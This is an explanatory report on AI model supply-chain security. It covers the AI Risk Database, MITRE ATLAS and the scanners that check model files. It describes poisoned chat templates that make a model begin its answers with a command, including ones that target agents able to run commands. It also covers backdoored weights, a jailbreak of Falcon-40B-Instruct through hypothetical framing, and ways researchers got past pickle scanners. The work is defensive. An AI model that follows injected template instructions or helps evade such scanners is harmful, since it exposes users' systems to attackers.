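Even an exact count of downloaders would not give the number of victims, because many of the attacks worked only if the user also took a further step, had an old library or used a particular setting. Signs of the attack itself, such as the mining income Pluto Security traced to the fake Qwen2 models, are better evidence of harm.

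## What did MITRE, Robust Intelligence and Indiana University build?

The AI Risk Database was a free website where developers could look up a public model before using it. Robust Intelligence released it on 29 March 2023. In *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023), the company promised test results and risk scores for more than 170,000 models. Developers at the time usually chose a model by its reputation or its producer's model card, and the company wanted to give them an outside opinion.

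MITRE and Indiana University joined that summer. MITRE (2023) announced on 9 August that an improved, open-source version of the database was on GitHub and that MITRE planned to eventually host the database among its ATLAS tools. By then the database covered over 260,000 models, according to Robust Intelligence (2023). MITRE would help describe and score the risks, while Indiana University was adding a way to examine the source code behind a model.

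Hyrum Anderson, who helped create the database at Robust Intelligence, said, "We want this to be VirusTotal for AI." VirusTotal is a website that checks a file with dozens of antivirus programs and shows what each one found. Chickowski quotes him in *AI Risk Database Tackles AI Supply Chain Risks*, an article for the security news site Dark Reading.

### Looking up a model's files

At launch, the database covered Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection of models for PyTorch users. People could search by a model's name, web address or package URL, a standard identifier that can specify an exact version.

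For each version, the database listed the files in the model repository and what the scans found in them. Robust Intelligence scanned pickle, PyTorch, NumPy, TensorFlow and YAML files (YAML is a text format for settings) for risky contents, such as a function that passes commands to the operating system. Users could also search by a function's name for models whose files contained it. The database also tracked files that appeared in more than one repository, so someone who found a bad file could look for other copies.

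The first scans found dozens of repositories with unsafe or vulnerable functions, but Robust Intelligence had not found a real attack. One function, eval, which runs text as code, appeared 54 times in YAML files, where it seemed to be used for arithmetic. The other cases looked harmless or were demonstrations and research, some of it by the company itself.

### What the tests measured

Robust Intelligence also ran models and counted how often they went wrong. It used three groups of tests:

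- Security tests gave the model inputs designed to fool it. One method for images, HopSkipJump, starts with a picture that the model gets wrong and makes it look more and more like the original, while checking that the model still gets it wrong. For text, the tests swapped in synonyms or lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one.
- Fairness tests compared how the model performed for different groups of people.
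- Operational tests compared the model's performance on its training data and on new data. They also made small, innocent changes to the input, such as flipping a picture or adding a typing error.

Robust Intelligence scored each model by comparing its pass rate with those of the other models it had tested, a method it called "grading on a curve". Half of the image classifiers failed at least 38% of the tests that made simple changes to pictures, so a classifier could fail more than a third of those tests and still be average. Three image classifiers with over 250,000 downloads were in the 36th percentile or lower, so popular models did not always score well.

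These tests measured how easily a model that hadn't been tampered with made mistakes. They weren't meant to find malicious models, so a backdoored model could score as well as a clean one. The file scans were more relevant to malicious code, but the company described their results separately from the scores, so a model could apparently score well even if it contained a dangerous file.

The tests also covered far fewer models than the launch announcement suggests. Robust Intelligence needed suitable data to test a model, so it tested only models whose producers had named a dataset that it could find. *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software* (Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues, 2025) covers 373,634 models collected from Hugging Face between February 2023 and January 2024, and only 5% had a training dataset in their metadata. At that rate, about 8,600 of the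 original 170,000 models would have qualified for testing. The company may have found more datasets by reading the model cards, but most models in the database probably had file scans and no test results.

### Reports from users

Anyone with a GitHub account could report a flaw in a model, ideally with enough detail for others to reproduce it, and other users could vote on the report. Robust Intelligence added automatic reports to start the collection. In its *Terms of Service* (2023), the company reserved the right to remove reports but accepted no duty to check them before they appeared. A mistaken report could therefore have stayed up unless other users noticed the mistake and voted it down.

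Few people seem to have taken part. MITRE's copy of the site, *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*, lists five top reports. A user called drhyrum, presumably Hyrum Anderson, wrote the first, which has five votes. It describes how to get around the safety training of Falcon-40B-Instruct, a language model from the United Arab Emirates, by asking for a hypothetical response. Indiana University wrote the other four, which have one vote between them. If the list is ordered by votes, only two reports on the site had any votes.

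### Tracing a model back to its source code

A repository on Hugging Face usually does not include the code that trained the model. That code may be on GitHub, and a data science laboratory at Indiana University's Kelley School of Business set out to find it. A gift from Robust Intelligence in summer 2023 supported the undergraduates who worked on the project. The laboratory's program worked in four steps:

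1. It downloaded a model's card and looked for links to GitHub.
2. It copied the code from each link.
3. It ran three free scanners on the code: Bandit for Python, Flawfinder for C and C++, and Semgrep for many languages.
4. It connected the results to the model.

Together, the scanners ran 277 checks for passwords left in the code, unsafe functions, openings for attacks through a website and a few problems specific to AI.

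MITRE said the tool would find publicly reported vulnerabilities, which are specific mistakes in specific programs and normally have CVE numbers. But these scanners mostly look for code patterns that are often risky, and sort them by CWE number, from MITRE's list of types of programming weakness. A result gives a programmer a reason to check the code, but an attacker may have no way to exploit the weakness.

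Some results had little to do with security. *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open-Source Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*, by Kathikar, Nair and colleagues, presented the laboratory's first results in 2023. The most common warning, with about 668,000 occurrences, was about the use of pickle, which is a real concern. The second most common, with about 255,000, was that programs had not "pinned" PyTorch's memory. Pinning keeps data in a fixed place in memory so that it can move to a graphics chip faster. It does not control who can read the data, though the researchers took it to be a way of keeping unauthorised people out.

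The bigger limitation was that the scanner had nothing to examine for about nine models in ten, because they had no GitHub link. Kathikar and colleagues found a link on the cards of 9% of about 110,000 models. Lazarine and colleagues later found links for 11% of their much larger collection. (They also give the number of linked models as 241,403, but that would be 65% of the collection, so the figure is probably a misprint for 41,403.)

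Lazarine and colleagues reported 6.75 million vulnerabilities in all, but only a small part came from code that model cards linked to.

| Where the code came from | GitHub repositories | Warnings | High-severity warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links on model cards | 6,554 | 510,346 | 32,640 |
| Links in research papers | 3,393 | 324,695 | 47,842 |
| Hugging Face's own GitHub account | 111 | 1,915 | 689 |
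| Other people's copies of Hugging Face's code | 28,067 | 5,834,884 | 537,815 |
| A GitHub search for "huggingface" | 990 | 79,899 | 5,987 |

Copies of Hugging Face's code produced 86% of the warnings. Thousands of people had copied the same few projects, so the total must include many repeated warnings about the same lines. Code linked from model cards produced under 8% of the warnings, with about five high-severity warnings per repository.

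Ben Lazarine, the doctoral student who presented the work at a university conference, thought the most interesting finding was that people who copied code often added new flaws or kept old ones that the original project had since fixed (Kelley School of Business). This is hard to reconcile with the scan results, in which an average copy had 172 low-severity warnings while all 111 originals together had 130. Few people change a project that much after copying it, so the team may have scanned the originals and the copies differently.

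### An entry for a model that draws butterflies

MITRE's *Vulnerabilities in Linked Code* (27 June 2024) is one of Indiana University's reports. It concerns luciolrv/sd-class-butterflies-32, a small image generator with five downloads and no likes. The report gives the model's exact version and a link from its README file to diffusion-models-class, a GitHub repository. The repository holds the materials for a free Hugging Face course in which students build a butterfly generator.

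Bandit and Semgrep produced three warnings about the course's code, all low-severity and of one type, CWE-676, "Use of Potentially Dangerous Function". According to its description, such a function can cause a vulnerability if a programmer uses it incorrectly but can also be used safely. The entry does not name the function or the line where it appears, so a reader would have to run the scanners again to find out whether there was a problem. The entry also includes a warning that the weaknesses "may not be explicit in the model itself".

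That warning is important because a weakness in training code does not normally pass into the weights. The weakness matters to someone who runs the code, for example to retrain the model. It could also matter if the code contained a password or access token that let a stranger change the model. The butterfly entry reports nothing like that, so someone who only wanted the model could have ignored all three warnings.

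The three other Indiana University reports on MITRE's front page also concern models whose names match exercises from Hugging Face's courses. Students' repositories often have the same automatically generated model card, with the same link, so the materials for one course could lead to a separate report for each student who uploaded an exercise.

### What happened to the database

MITRE went on to host the database. In November 2023, MITRE (2023) listed it among the open-source tools the ATLAS team was working on, and the butterfly report shows the partners were still adding to it the following summer. The site was still online in August 2026, and MITRE described it there as continuously updated.

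There is little sign of recent work on the database. The terms of service on MITRE's site date from April 2023 and still list Robust Intelligence as the operator, with the company's old web address. The instructions in MITRE's *AI Risk Database*, the guide to the source code, specify version 1 of Docker Compose, a program for starting several connected services at once. Docker stopped updating that version in July 2023. Someone could still adapt the code and run a private copy, but they would also have to add up-to-date scan results.

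Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and had completed the purchase by 24 September (Cisco, *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI*, 2024). Robust Intelligence became the core of two Cisco projects, a security product called AI Defense and a research team called Foundation AI (Cisco). AI Defense scans model files and repositories, as the database did, but for paying customers. Cisco also offers to automatically block models that contain a malicious payload, have an unsuitable licence or come from a region the customer has prohibited.

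Neither MITRE nor Cisco seems to have explained publicly why the database faded. The sale is an obvious possible reason, since it made the database's creator part of a company that sells a similar service. Cost is another, because Hugging Face now has more than ten times as many models as the database covered in August 2023. MITRE's AI security work has also moved on. *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense research programme, describes a new way of organising ATLAS's data and tools for rehearsing attacks on chatbots.

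### Who does the same job now

No single public service has clearly replaced the database, but several offer some of its functions. The closest for file scans is Insights DB, the Protect AI database now on Palo Alto Networks' website. Anyone can look up a model there, and people who report new threats can earn a reward, according to Palo Alto Networks' page *CIRCL / vulnerability-severity-classification-roberta-base*. Each result applies to a particular version of a model. An earlier page, Protect AI's *distilbert / distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, covers the model that Robust Intelligence used to demonstrate its search in 2023. It lists a scan date for each version except one, which is marked "Never scanned".

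The nearest equivalent for scores is RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, launched in September 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). It grades each model from A to F, using automated attacks on the model and public information about it.

Two other services collect reports of flaws. AVID's *Database* separates reports of single events from descriptions of recurring weaknesses, and can link both to ATLAS. FLARE-AI, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University helped build, sends a report to the developers, vendors and government agencies that can act on it. It does this because the same flaw may exist in dozens of products built on one model, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

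VirusTotal itself now works with Hugging Face too, according to an entry in the references of *ShadowPickle* (2026).

### Was a "VirusTotal for AI" a good idea?

The basic idea still makes sense because thousands of developers download the same models, and it is wasteful for each of them to repeat the same scans. Shared results also help researchers. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used Protect AI's database to study where flagged models end up. A public index of files could also help after an attack. The poisoned timdedid model remained in Ollama's library after Hugging Face had disabled the original, and an index covering both sites might have helped people find the copy sooner.

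But the AI Risk Database was less useful than VirusTotal in some ways. Many competing companies check each file on VirusTotal, so users can see when they disagree. The AI Risk Database relied mainly on one company's tests, although it invited others to contribute. Its terms of service also banned commercial use without written permission, and automated access except through an approved interface. A company that wanted its servers to check every model before loading it would have needed the operator's permission or its own copy of the database.

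The scores also differed from VirusTotal's results, which address the narrower question of whether a file is malicious. A model's overall quality has many parts, and a single number can hide a serious weakness in one of them. RiskRubric, for example, rates transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. If its formula were a plain average, a model with 75 in all six would get 75 overall, but so would one with 90 in five and zero in security. A company about to connect a model to its customer records should reject the second. The real formula may be better, but any formula determines how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, and the right balance depends on how the model will be used.

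A developer also cannot tell from a low score what to fix. The security company Snyk points out in *Why We Rebuilt Evo AI Model Risk Scoring* that a coding agent that follows hostile instructions hidden in code comments needs different protection than a chatbot that users can persuade to break its safety rules. Snyk sells a product that makes this distinction, but the point is sound.

Missing results can mislead people even more than a bad scoring formula. A model with no warnings might have passed every check or never been checked. In the AI Risk Database, models without a named dataset could not be tested for behaviour, and models without a GitHub link could not have their source code scanned. Most models on Hugging Face had neither. For a developer deciding whether to trust a model, a list of its completed checks, with the date and version for each, would have been more useful than a score.

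## What does MITRE ATLAS cover, and what does it leave out?

ATLAS is a catalogue of attack methods that gives security teams common names for what attackers do, with examples. MITRE recommends it for assessing threats and for red teaming, in which people attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Users can't look up a particular model in ATLAS, as they could in the AI Risk Database.

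### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, has four main kinds of entry. Release 2026.07, from the end of July, contains:

- 16 tactics, which are attackers' goals. Most match tactics in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access (getting into a system) and Exfiltration (stealing data). Two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI.
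- 101 techniques, which are methods of reaching those goals, and 77 narrower sub-techniques. Each has a number, such as AML.T0010, or T0010 for short.
- 37 mitigations, which are defences.
- 68 case studies of attacks, by criminals or by researchers.

A case study breaks an attack into steps, and MITRE assigns each step a tactic and a technique. In one, a team at Palo Alto Networks tested a model that detects malicious web traffic. They found a published paper on such detectors, collected about 60 million traffic records and trained a similar model. They then altered malicious traffic until the detector rated it harmless with over 80% confidence. Readers can look up the technique for any of these steps and find other attacks that used it.

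### What the maturity labels mean

Every technique has one of three maturity labels. Feasible means the method has worked in research. Demonstrated means someone has shown it working on a realistic system, for example in a red-team exercise. Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the July release, 18 are Feasible, 92 are Demonstrated and 68 are Realized.

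According to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, users can filter the ATLAS website by label to help separate emerging threats from mature ones. But a single incident is enough for a Realized label, so the label does not show how common an attack is.

The incident may also have little to do with the reader's concern. For example, Training Data Poisoning (T0020) is marked Realized, and two of the real incidents in ATLAS fit it, but neither put a backdoor in a model that people downloaded. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Around 2020, somebody flooded VirusTotal with altered copies of a piece of ransomware, many of which did not work but still counted as ransomware.

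### The supply-chain entries

Four ATLAS techniques cover a malicious model's path from attacker to victim. The attacker alters the model (Manipulate AI Model, T0018) and publishes it (Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, T0115). The victim then acquires it (AI Supply Chain Compromise, T0010) and uses it (User Execution, T0011). ATLAS rates all four techniques as Realized, but the ratings of their sub-techniques vary.

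Manipulate AI Model has a sub-technique for each of the main ways of tampering with a model:

| Sub-technique | What the attacker changes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Poison AI Model (T0018.000) | The weights, directly or through training | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture (T0018.001) | The operations that use the weights | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware (T0018.002) | The model file, by adding hostile code | Realized |
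| Modify Prompt Construction Logic (T0018.003) | The chat template, tokenizer settings or similar parts | Demonstrated |

These labels are a fair summary of the public evidence as of July. Attackers had repeatedly put malware in model files, while the best-documented backdoors in weights, architectures and templates came from researchers. MITRE added the template entry on 31 July 2026.

The July release no longer contains T0058, Publish Poisoned Models, which older guides may cite. A new entry, T0115.001, labeled Realized, now covers publishing poisoned models, including models with tampered weights, settings, architecture or code.

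AI Supply Chain Compromise is broader than downloaded models. Its six sub-techniques cover everything that goes into an AI system:

| Sub-technique | What the attacker tampers with | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (T0010.000) | The chips that run models | Feasible |
| AI Software (T0010.001) | Libraries and other programs for building or running models | Realized |
| Data (T0010.002) | Training data or its labels | Realized |
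| Model (T0010.003) | A model from an outside source | Realized |
| Container Registry (T0010.004) | A store of container images, which may have models inside | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool (T0010.005) | A tool that an AI agent can use | Realized |

The container entry shows that models are also distributed outside the hubs. In 2023, the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries exposed on the internet, with images that held over 1,000 different models. About 70% of the registries let outsiders change their contents, so an attacker could have replaced a company's model without going through Hugging Face.

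The most important entry on the victim's side is Unsafe AI Artifacts (T0011.000), which MITRE rates as Realized. It covers files that cause harm when someone loads them or runs inference with them, and its examples include chat templates and tokenizer data. MITRE specifies that such a file need not exploit a software vulnerability and can instead misuse a feature that is working as designed. A poisoned template therefore counts as an unsafe artifact, even though Hugging Face did not accept Pillar Security's report as a vulnerability.

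A few other techniques cover the tricks that make a bad model look trustworthy:

- Masquerading (T0074, Realized) includes taking over an abandoned account name on Hugging Face.
- Corrupt AI Model (T0076, Realized) means damaging a malicious file so that a scanner cannot read it fully, although its code still runs.
- AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (T0111, Demonstrated) means building up downloads, stars or a good record before an attack.
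- AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109, Realized) means replacing a trusted component with a harmful version.

### Case studies on model hubs

Five of the 68 case studies are mainly about models on Hugging Face. MITRE classifies one as an incident and the other four as exercises.

| Case study | Type | When it happened or became public | Added to ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | Exercise | July 2023 | October 2023 |
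| Organization Confusion on Hugging Face | Exercise | August 2023 | April 2025 |
| Malicious Models on Hugging Face | Incident | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Poisoned GGUF Templates | Exercise | June 2025 | July 2026 |
| Model Namespace Reuse | Exercise | September 2025 | July 2026 |

The incident involved the two nullifAI models that ReversingLabs found. Earlier sections described the others, except for Organization Confusion. In that case, a researcher known as threlfall_hax created Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations, and employees who thought the accounts were official asked to join. The researcher then had full access to any models they uploaded and could have replaced them with malicious versions. The researcher also showed that malware in a model could give an attacker access to the victim organisation's systems.

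This attack would get past a rule that staff may download models only from their own company's account. The company would also have to tell them which account is real.

### Mapping the Mir2k campaign

The July release came out almost four months before Mir2k published its two poisoned GGUF models, so the matches below are an interpretation, not MITRE's.

| What happened | Closest ATLAS entry | Label in July |
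|---|---|---|
| Mir2k opened a Hugging Face account. | Establish Accounts (T0021) | Realized |
| It created 12 empty repositories with the names of expected models. | Masquerading (T0074) | Realized |
| It hid a Windows program at the end of two model files. | Embed Malware (T0018.002) | Realized |
| It published the files as uncensored models. | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (T0115.001) | Realized |
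| It replaced the clean chat templates with poisoned ones. | Modify Prompt Construction Logic (T0018.003) | Demonstrated |
| People downloaded the models. | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (T0010.003) | Realized |
| When someone used a model, the template told it to begin with a command. | Unsafe AI Artifacts (T0011.000) | Realized |
| The attack relied on the user to paste the command into PowerShell. | User Execution (T0011), with Command and Scripting Interpreter (T0050) | Realized; Demonstrated |
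| The hidden program could steal saved passwords. | Unsecured Credentials (T0055), roughly | Realized |

Most of the campaign fits ATLAS well, but Embed Malware is a loose match. MITRE's example for that entry is a pickle file, whose code runs as the model loads. Mir2k's program did nothing until a command from the template extracted it. ATLAS can record the hidden program and the poisoned template as two techniques, but a list of techniques does not show that each was nearly useless without the other. A case study can show this by explaining how one step leads to the next.

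The mapping is also incomplete near the end, because ATLAS has no techniques for some of the trojan's other abilities, such as recording keystrokes. These are ordinary malware behaviour, which ATT&CK covers. Many ATLAS entries link to their ATT&CK equivalents, and a security team investigating a case like this would need both frameworks.

### Was it a rug pull?

MITRE describes a rug pull as an attack in which someone publishes something legitimate, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a harmful update. In one case study, an attacker registered the name postmark-mcp on npm in 2025 and published a working tool that let AI agents send email through the email service Postmark. Once the tool had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that secretly sent them a copy of every email.

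Mir2k's campaign fits less well. Its files contained the trojan from the start, so there was never a legitimate version, and Mir2k waited only two to four days before changing the templates. Also, many software projects install new package versions automatically, but someone who has downloaded a GGUF file keeps the old template until they download the file again. Mir2k's change therefore mainly affected new users, whereas the Postmark attacker targeted existing ones.

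The term "rug pull" still seems to fit Mir2k's templates, though not the model as a whole. MITRE explains that people often examine a component most closely when they first consider using it, and a rug pull gets around that inspection. Mir2k's clean templates could have done the same. But an investigator who recorded the campaign only as a rug pull might advise people to go back to the earlier version, which still had the trojan.

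### Should the template entry now be Realized?

The template entry's Demonstrated label was reasonable in July. MITRE added the entry on the same day that it added a case study of the experiments by Fogel and colleagues, in which researchers attacked their own test systems. In November, Mir2k and timdedid used poisoned templates against the public, so the label should now be Realized.

Nobody has confirmed a victim of the November models, but MITRE does not seem to have required one before when labeling a technique Realized. It gives that label to Corrupt AI Model, and the only case study that fits that technique is the one about the nullifAI models. Those may have been only a proof of concept, whereas the November models were aimed at the public, which is a stronger reason to use the label.

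MITRE updates ATLAS monthly and may have changed the label since July. If it hasn't, a security team that filters the website for Realized techniques will not see the template entry, but will still see Unsafe AI Artifacts, which mentions templates among many other things.

### Which mitigations would have helped?

The mitigations are short, general advice. Seven apply directly to downloaded models, and Mir2k's attack is a useful test of how much they help.

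| Mitigation | What it asks for | Likely effect on Mir2k's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) | Check each file's checksum | None for a first download, because the attacker published the file and its checksum would match |
| Code Signing (M0013) | Check digital signatures on software and models | Little, unless the user accepted only producers they already trusted |
| Restrict Library Loading (M0011) | Stop files such as pickles from loading untrusted code | None, because the GGUF file ran no code on loading |
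| Vulnerability Scanning (M0016) | Look for unsafe calls in model files and known flaws in software | Good only if the scanner also checked templates and leftover data |
| Validate AI Model (M0008) | Test the model, including for backdoor triggers | Good after the template changed, since every answer was meant to begin with the command; none before |
| User Training (M0018) | Teach developers about malicious models | Possibly decisive, because the user had to paste the command |
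| AI Bill of Materials (M0023) | Keep a list of what went into each AI system | No prevention, but a quick way to find copies after the warning |

Checksums and restricted loading, the two most technical checks on the list, would not have protected a new user, but they are still worth having against other attacks. A checksum would expose a file that someone replaced after a company approved it, and restricted loading stops many malicious pickle files.

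None of the 37 mitigation descriptions includes advice to read a downloaded model's chat template or compare it with the original producer's. MITRE last revised the scanning description in December 2025, seven months before it added the template technique. That description does include the advice that scanners should be able to handle files too damaged to load completely, a lesson from the nullifAI models. MITRE could easily improve it by adding a similar line about templates.

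The timdedid models call for different defences because they targeted agents that could run commands. ATLAS recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs (M0026), having a person approve its actions (M0029) and isolating its tools from the rest of the system (M0032). Any of these could have stopped the agent from downloading and running the script, even if nobody had noticed the poisoned template.

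### How entries get into ATLAS

Much of ATLAS's recent growth comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member companies in 2024. The phase that ended with the April 2026 release had 16 contributors, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Siemens and HCA Healthcare. Cunningham and Dotter say the project helped produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies.

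The project also made it easier for outsiders to propose entries and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. It helped produce the first Rapid Response Report, a type of analysis for urgent events that can be published before a full set of new entries is ready.

The contributors to ATLAS are mostly security companies, banks and other large users of AI, which probably helps keep it relevant to attacks on companies. Fujitsu is a contributor, and its European research arm worked with Pillar Security on the template experiments. Hugging Face is not listed, although it probably has the best data on malicious uploads.

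Companies are often reluctant to disclose attacks publicly, so since October 2024 MITRE has also run an incident-sharing scheme. Organisations can submit anonymised reports, and MITRE considers those that do for membership of a group that receives such reports from others. The scheme could reveal attacks that would otherwise stay secret, but people outside the group cannot easily tell how many of the reports involve downloaded models.

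ATLAS has monthly releases, but a known attack can still take months to appear in it. The nullifAI case took about two months, the case about abandoned Hugging Face names took almost eleven, and the template case took about thirteen from Pillar Security's first report. A company that waited for an ATLAS entry before acting would have been late in the last two cases.

### What ATLAS cannot tell a defender

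ATLAS has no probabilities or severity scores. It lists Poison AI Model and Embed Malware side by side without showing how likely a developer is to encounter either. The maturity labels help a little, because they separate attacks that have happened from those that have not, but an attack that happened once gets the same label as one that happens every day.

The labels are not always consistent. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (T0052.001) is labeled only Feasible, although its description refers to several real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering company Arup $25 million. The entry for taking over a computer through malicious models or data (T0112.001) is also labeled Feasible, even though Embed Malware is labeled Realized and the nullifAI case study describes real models that gave an attacker control of the victim's system. A security team should read the entry and its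 case studies before ruling out a technique because of its label.

ATLAS also depends on what people report and what MITRE chooses to write up. Only 18 of the 68 case studies are incidents, and in one of those, about the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, it was researchers who found an exposed code repository. The July release has no case study of the fake Privacy Filter, which topped Hugging Face's trending list in May. The share of case studies about model hubs therefore doesn't measure how often attackers use them.

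MITRE gives no evidence of how well the mitigations work. For example, it recommends testing models for backdoor triggers but gives no success rate for such tests. A company could follow every relevant mitigation and still not know how much risk remained.

ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it is little help with problems that nobody caused deliberately. An honest producer who publishes weights in pickle format has not carried out an ATLAS technique, although the format makes a later attack easier. A missing training-data record or an outdated, unmaintained model is not an ATLAS technique either.

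OWASP, a software-security non-profit, partly fills some of these gaps with its list of ten main risks for language-model applications. The 2025 edition puts supply-chain risks third, and data and model poisoning fourth. The supply-chain entry includes outdated models and unclear licences, which are risks even without an attacker. It also warns about malicious adapters and merged models, while ATLAS mentions adapters only as a way to remove a model's safety training. The list is easier for a developer to take in than ATLAS's 178 techniques, but it does not break attacks into steps.

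NIST, the US standards agency, published a more academic taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control, and treats predictive and generative AI separately. It covers research on defences and their limits more fully than ATLAS does, but has no comparable collection of step-by-step cases.

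## How well do scanners detect malicious models?

Scanners catch most of the malicious pickle files already found on Hugging Face. But researchers who design new attacks to evade them usually succeed, and some scanners flag many harmless models. Most scanners classify a file by the names of the functions it would call, and these names often aren't enough to tell an attack from a normal model.

### Lists of forbidden and allowed functions

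A pickle file normally names every function it needs, so a scanner can collect the names without running the file. The simplest scanners compare these names with a denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous, such as those that pass commands to the operating system. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, mainly works this way. It misses any dangerous function that is not on the list. Python has many such functions, because a harmless-looking function in one library may call a dangerous one in another.

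A scanner that uses an allowlist flags every function that is not on the list. Fickling, a free tool from the security company Trail of Bits, allows only a few basic functions by default. This makes it hard to evade, but Fickling also flags the machine-learning library functions that most real models need.

PickleScan uses both kinds of list. JFrog, which has found three flaws in PickleScan, still calls it the leading open-source tool for scanning pickle models. Hugging Face runs its own version. When a model uses a function on neither list, Hugging Face shows the function's name and leaves the user to decide.

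Scanners can't reliably identify malicious models by function names alone, because some functions have both harmless and harmful uses. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Many YOLO models, which find objects in pictures, need getattr to load, but an attacker can use it to get a dangerous function. Qin and colleagues ran ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe". All three scanners flagged all 21 files, most of which were YOLO models using getattr normally.

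### Working out what a file would do

Qin and colleagues built a scanner called DITTO that looks at how a file uses each function. It works in four steps:

1. It lets the model's usual library, such as PyTorch, open the file and find the pickle inside.
2. It takes over before the pickle runs and follows the instructions itself. If a function is not on PyTorch's allowlist, DITTO uses a placeholder instead of the real function.
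3. It records what the file would have done with each placeholder, including the arguments it would have passed.
4. It removes the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is just rebuilding a model.

In one malicious file from Hugging Face, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two. The file imported eval, the Python function that runs text as code, and called it on text from the same file. A YOLO model's use of getattr looks different because it only fetches part of the model.

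Another approach is to load the file in an isolated environment and monitor what happens, as ModelTracer, the program that Casey and colleagues used to search Hugging Face, does. ModelTracer can detect an attack regardless of which function the attacker used, as long as it looks for the resulting action. It does not count reading or writing files as suspicious, so it misses malware that only does that. Malware can also evade detection by waiting, or by doing nothing if it detects that it is in a virtual machine.

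### Checking GGUF files

GGUF files need different checks because they don't import functions. A scanner can look for a hidden program by comparing the position where the last tensor ends with the length of the file. According to Faisal, the program in Mir2k's files took up 11.47 megabytes after that point, which is far too much to be padding.

Templates are harder to check automatically because legitimate ones also contain conditions and add text. Splunk looked for templates that differed from common ones or from those a model had inherited, which can save a lot of reading. Pillar Security reports that Hugging Face had over 180,000 quantized models in January 2026, most of them in GGUF, and that only around 2,600 had distinct chat templates. A team could read that many, starting with those whose conditions depend on particular words from the user.

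Düzgün's gguf-radar runs both checks and can rebuild a clean copy of a file. But Düzgün demonstrated other hiding places in GGUF files, so a file that passes both checks could still contain something harmful.

### What Hugging Face scans and what it blocks

Hugging Face scans every file whenever someone uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It uses the antivirus program ClamAV, its own version of PickleScan, and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Since October 2025 it has also shown results from VirusTotal, so users can see them before downloading a file (VirusTotal, 2025).

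These scanners check for different things. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that ClamAV looks for ordinary malware and doesn't cover pickle attacks. JFrog's scanner examines any code it finds for signs of malicious use, because code in a model file "is not always malicious" (Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*). JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's product, Xray, does not, or vice versa.

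Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's pickle scan results for files in popular new repositories. Of the files with a result, 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". With about a third of these files labeled "caution", users may learn to ignore the label. About 7% of the pickle files had no valid result. Hugging Face says a file without a badge may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean the file passed.

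Hugging Face's warnings advise a model's owner to remove the suspicious file, but they don't stop anyone from downloading the model. People could still download test-lora-weights, for example, after Hugging Face had flagged it. Many users won't see the page with the warning. Protect AI pointed out in 2024 that someone who downloaded and loaded a flagged model from a program got no warning. Hugging Face does disable malicious models, but in most of the cases described earlier it did so after an outside researcher had reported them.

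### How researchers got past the scanners

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested for three kinds of gap in PickleScan, ModelScan, and the Hugging Face and Protect AI scanners that run on the hub.

The first weakness was in how scanners open files. A model library may accept a pickle that is compressed or packed inside another archive, and a scanner that can't open the package never sees the pickle. The researchers found 22 ways that five common libraries could load a pickle. They tested each with an obvious attack that a scanner should have caught if it reached the pickle. All four scanners missed the attack in 19 of the 22 cases.

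They also found nine kinds of damaged or unusual file that made a scanner stop with an error, although the model could still load. Seven of these got past all four scanners.

Finally, they searched Python's built-in libraries and three popular packages for functions that an attacker could misuse. They found 133 and put each in an ordinary pickle file that every scanner could open. Protect AI's scanner did best but still missed 89%. The others missed all or nearly all.

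These figures show what a skilled attacker could do. They don't mean scanners miss 89% of real attacks, because the researchers were looking for functions the scanners weren't built to detect.

*ShadowPickle* tested three kinds of attack in which some of the harmful code is outside the pickle file. In the first two, the pickle calls a function from a package that the victim has installed or from a Python file that comes with the model. In the third, the attacker persuades the victim to install a package that replaces a trusted part of Python, so the pickle calls a function that is on the allowlist but no longer does what it should.

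The researchers made 1,000 malicious models of each of three kinds and ran five free tools on them. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 3,000. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked every model of the first two kinds but only 39 of the third kind, which used a replaced part of Python. The researchers then uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face. The site's own pickle scanner marked the first two kinds as suspicious and missed the third, while the other four scanners on the site missed the basic version of all three.

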